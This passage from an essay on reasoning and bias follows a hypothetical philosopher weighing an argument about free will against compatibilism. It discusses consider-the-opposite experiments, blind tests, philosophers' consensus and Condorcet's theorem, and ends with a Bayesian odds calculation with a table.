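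Considering the opposite may have produced these results simply by moving people towards the middle. That helps someone who is too confident, but it would also weaken a belief that deserved its confidence. Another possible explanation is that people judge an outcome by how easily they can think of reasons for it. If so, the exercise could backfire for Hannah. She has just spent an evening failing to see how compatibilism could be true, so she will be slow to think of reasons for it and may take the difficulty as further evidence against it. In one experiment, considering an alternative helped only if people found it believable, so she would do better to read a compatibilist who believes the view than to invent a defence of it herself.

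The exercise can also fail to change a conclusion. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers material from a Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. After analysing it, the officers received new evidence that left him at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Some had to list ways this evidence supported their analysis, and others had to list ways it contradicted their analysis. Those who listed support then rated his guilt at about 43 out of 100, and those who listed contradictions rated it at about 44.

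Officers who had looked for contradictions did suggest more ways of testing their assumptions. But this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only those who had followed their instructions. There may also have been little bias to remove, since people in a pilot study who saw only the first, more incriminating part of the material rated the man's guilt at just 51.

### Would it convince you if you disliked the conclusion?

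One way to consider the opposite is to ask whether you would think as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Axt and To report that asking people this made their judgments of research less one-sided.

The question is harder to ask about a philosophical argument. The same experiment could have produced different results, but an argument with a different conclusion would need at least one different premise. Hannah can instead keep the argument and apply it to somebody she would rather blame. Suppose a former flatmate once read her diary aloud at a party. If determinism means that Hannah had no control over telling her friend's secret, then the flatmate had no control over reading out the diary. Hannah may then find that the argument looks weaker, and that she wants to know what "could have done otherwise" means.

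If so, something besides the argument has affected at least one of her reactions, because the premises are the same in both cases. The test doesn't show which reaction to trust. Guilt may have made her judge the argument too leniently when it excused her, or anger may have made her judge it too harshly when it excused the flatmate. If she finds the argument equally convincing both times, that is only weak evidence that her wish isn't what convinced her, since she knows how a fair person is supposed to answer. The test works better if she thinks about the flatmate first, before she has noticed that the argument would also excuse her.

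### Judge without knowing whose it is

The psychologist Barry Beyerstein proposed a test for astrologers, graphologists and others who claim to read character. *Forer effect*, in the Skeptic's Dictionary, quotes it in full. The practitioner writes sketches for many clients, and somebody replaces the names with codes. Every client then reads all the sketches and picks the one that fits best. If the sketches are accurate and specific enough to each client, clients should pick their own more often than chance would predict.

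If 20 clients guess at random, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, so on average one will be. Four or more correct picks would happen less than 2% of the time. Beyerstein says no occult or pseudoscientific method has passed. The test shows whether people can use their sense of what fits them to tell one sketch from another, which Forer's students never had a chance to find out. Because it still relies on that sense, it can't show that a sketch is accurate.

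Arguments about free will can't be matched to owners, because if the argument against compatibilism is sound, it is sound for everybody. But Hannah can test blind whether her feeling that an argument is right distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. A friend could collect 20 sound arguments and 20 with a known mistake, on subjects she doesn't care about, and shuffle them. Suppose 17 of the sound ones and 16 of the faulty ones feel right to her. Her feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, and is almost useless as evidence that an argument is sound. If only four of the faulty ones feel right, the ratio is 0.85/0.20, or 4.25.

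This adaptation has two weaknesses. With only 20 arguments of each kind, luck could easily change either count by two or three. The friend also needs arguments whose quality nobody disputes, and most of those will come from mathematics or everyday life. Someone who is good at spotting mistakes in arithmetic may still miss mistakes about responsibility.

It may also help Hannah to forget that an argument is hers. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues asked people to give reasons for their answers to logic problems and then to assess other people's reasons. One of these arguments was really their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it. But about half of the participants did notice, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so the others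 may not have been paying attention to anyone's arguments, including their own. Hannah could write down her argument and reread it in a few months, when she might read it more as a stranger would.

### How much do other people help?

One remedy for the blind spot is to ask somebody else. Hannah can ask her colleague which premise he rejects and why, then examine his answer without having to trust either his judgment or her own. Asking him whether she is biased is less useful. He can see that her conclusion suits her, but people are often too quick to see bias in anyone who disagrees with them. Pronin and colleagues trace this to people's assumption that they see things as they are, so that anyone who sees them differently must have been influenced by something. If the colleague is a compatibilist, his opinion about whether she is biased is not much more reliable than hers.

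Even a formal arrangement of this kind has only modest effects. After the wrongful conviction that the German officers studied, the Dutch police began appointing an investigator from outside the team to challenge its theory. Lenz and colleagues say this can encourage reflection, but that a lot depends on how open the team leader is to criticism.

Hannah could also consult philosophers as a group, 59% of whom favoured compatibilism in the 2020 survey. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about when a majority is likely to be right. It applies when the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has the same chance of being right. In a group of 101 people, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if that chance is 60%, but only about 2% of the time if it is 40%.

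Smith uses this theorem to argue that agreement among philosophers gives no reason, not even a weak one, to think that they are right. Philosophers may be independent enough, since they read one another but mostly make up their own minds, but Smith doubts that they are competent enough. Inquiry tends to make people more confident of what they already believed, so a philosopher's chance of being right depends heavily on whether she started out right. We can't know how many philosophers started out right without already knowing the answer.

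Smith allows that agreement may be more informative on narrow or abstract questions, because few people have strong opinions about them before studying them. Whether we have free will is not such a question, but whether a particular argument against compatibilism is sound may be one. A philosopher's education can supply a strong opinion even on abstract questions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his generation at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who had studied at Harvard did not.

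One objection is that philosophers sometimes change their minds. Frank Jackson, who invented the story of Mary and the black-and-white room, later rejected his own argument. Smith replies that a bias is only a tendency, and that such changes are rare. Another objection is that scientists are just as biased, yet we trust them when they agree. Smith answers that scientists agree more about what counts as evidence, and that experiments eventually make some positions too hard to defend.

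Smith's argument shows that a majority of philosophers can't be strong evidence, but "no reason at all" is too strong. Suppose Hannah thinks there is a 60% chance that philosophers are right about free will 60% of the time, and a 40% chance that they are right only 40% of the time. A large compatibilist majority is then 1.5 times as probable if compatibilism is true as if it is false, and would raise her probability for compatibilism from 0.5 to 0.6. Surveying ten times as many philosophers would add almost nothing, because her remaining doubt is about whether philosophers do better than chance on this question. The majority would be no evidence at all only if she thought they were as likely to do worse than chance as better.

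### When a convincing argument should not convince you

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals. Then the replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This cycle ended only when he began to read other cranks. Their theories were nearly as persuasive, but they contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

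Alexander's reasoning is the same as the reasoning about Hannah's 0.85 and 0.80. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he had before hearing it. He mostly limits this policy to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He is glad that some people don't follow it, because only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

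He goes further than his reasoning justifies when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a small probability unchanged rather than reducing it to zero. The policy is also easy to abuse, because someone can use it as an excuse to ignore only the arguments she dislikes.

Hannah can't copy Alexander's solution, because philosophers don't agree about free will the way archaeologists do about Velikovsky. But she could test herself the way he found out that he was gullible, by reading the best case she can find for compatibilism, then one for libertarianism, then one for the view that nobody has free will whether or not determinism is true. No two of these positions can both be true. If all three cases feel exactly right to her, at least two of them contain a mistake, and she has learned, without needing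 to know which position is correct, that unsound arguments can easily give her this feeling.

### Hannah's evening in numbers

Suppose that Hannah began her evening with even odds, and count incompatibilism as true whenever compatibilism is false. She gives her search a 5% chance of finding a way to reconcile free will with determinism if there is one, and no chance of seeming to find one if there isn't. Her failure is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as probable if incompatibilism is true. Arguments like the one she met feel right to her 85% of the time when they are sound and 80% of the time when they are not. To keep things simple, treat these as her chances of having the feeling if incompatibilism is true and if it is false. That gives a ratio of about 1.06. She would have wanted an excuse either way, so her wish has a ratio of 1. Multiplying everything together gives

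new odds = 1.05 × 1.06 × 1 × (1:1) ≈ 1.12:1

or a probability of about 0.53. She went to bed convinced, on evidence that should hardly have moved her.

The result depends mainly on the two ratios, as the table shows.

| Hannah's situation | Ratio from the failed search | Ratio from the feeling | Probability of incompatibilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Her search had a 50% chance of success | 2 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
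| Her search had a 90% chance of success | 10 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Only 20% of unsound arguments feel right to her | 1.05 | 4.25 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the failure and the feeling are independent, in the sense that whether incompatibilism is true or false, learning that her search failed doesn't change how likely the argument is to feel right. This is doubtful, because the argument may feel right to her because she couldn't find an answer to it. If that is the whole explanation, the feeling is no further evidence and she should stop at 0.51.

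Her wish may also have biased her reasoning, even though it isn't evidence. If it made her give up early, her s was lower than she thought. If it would have made almost any argument for incompatibilism feel right, the ratio from the feeling is closer to 1. If she counts the survey of philosophers as favouring compatibilism by 1.5 to 1, and her even odds didn't already take it into account, her probability for incompatibilism falls to 0.43, which puts her on the other side.

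A checked proof would change the result far more than any of this. Suppose somebody gave a proof that compatibilism is false from premises that compatibilists accept, and several compatibilists checked it line by line without finding a mistake. If this is 1,000 times as likely to happen when incompatibilism is true as when it is false, Hannah's probability rises to 0.999, whether or not she counts anything from her evening.

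Compatibilists reject the premises of the Classical Incompatibilist Argument, so it is not a proof of this kind. But the calculation leaves out any reasons for those premises other than how they feel. If the argument's key phrase keeps the same meaning throughout, the argument is valid, so Hannah can't consistently think its conclusion less probable than both premises being true. If she keeps incompatibilism at 0.53, she can give at most 0.53 to both premises being true, however obvious each one looks. If she finds independent reasons to put that probability at 0.8, she should put incompatibilism at 0.8 or higher.
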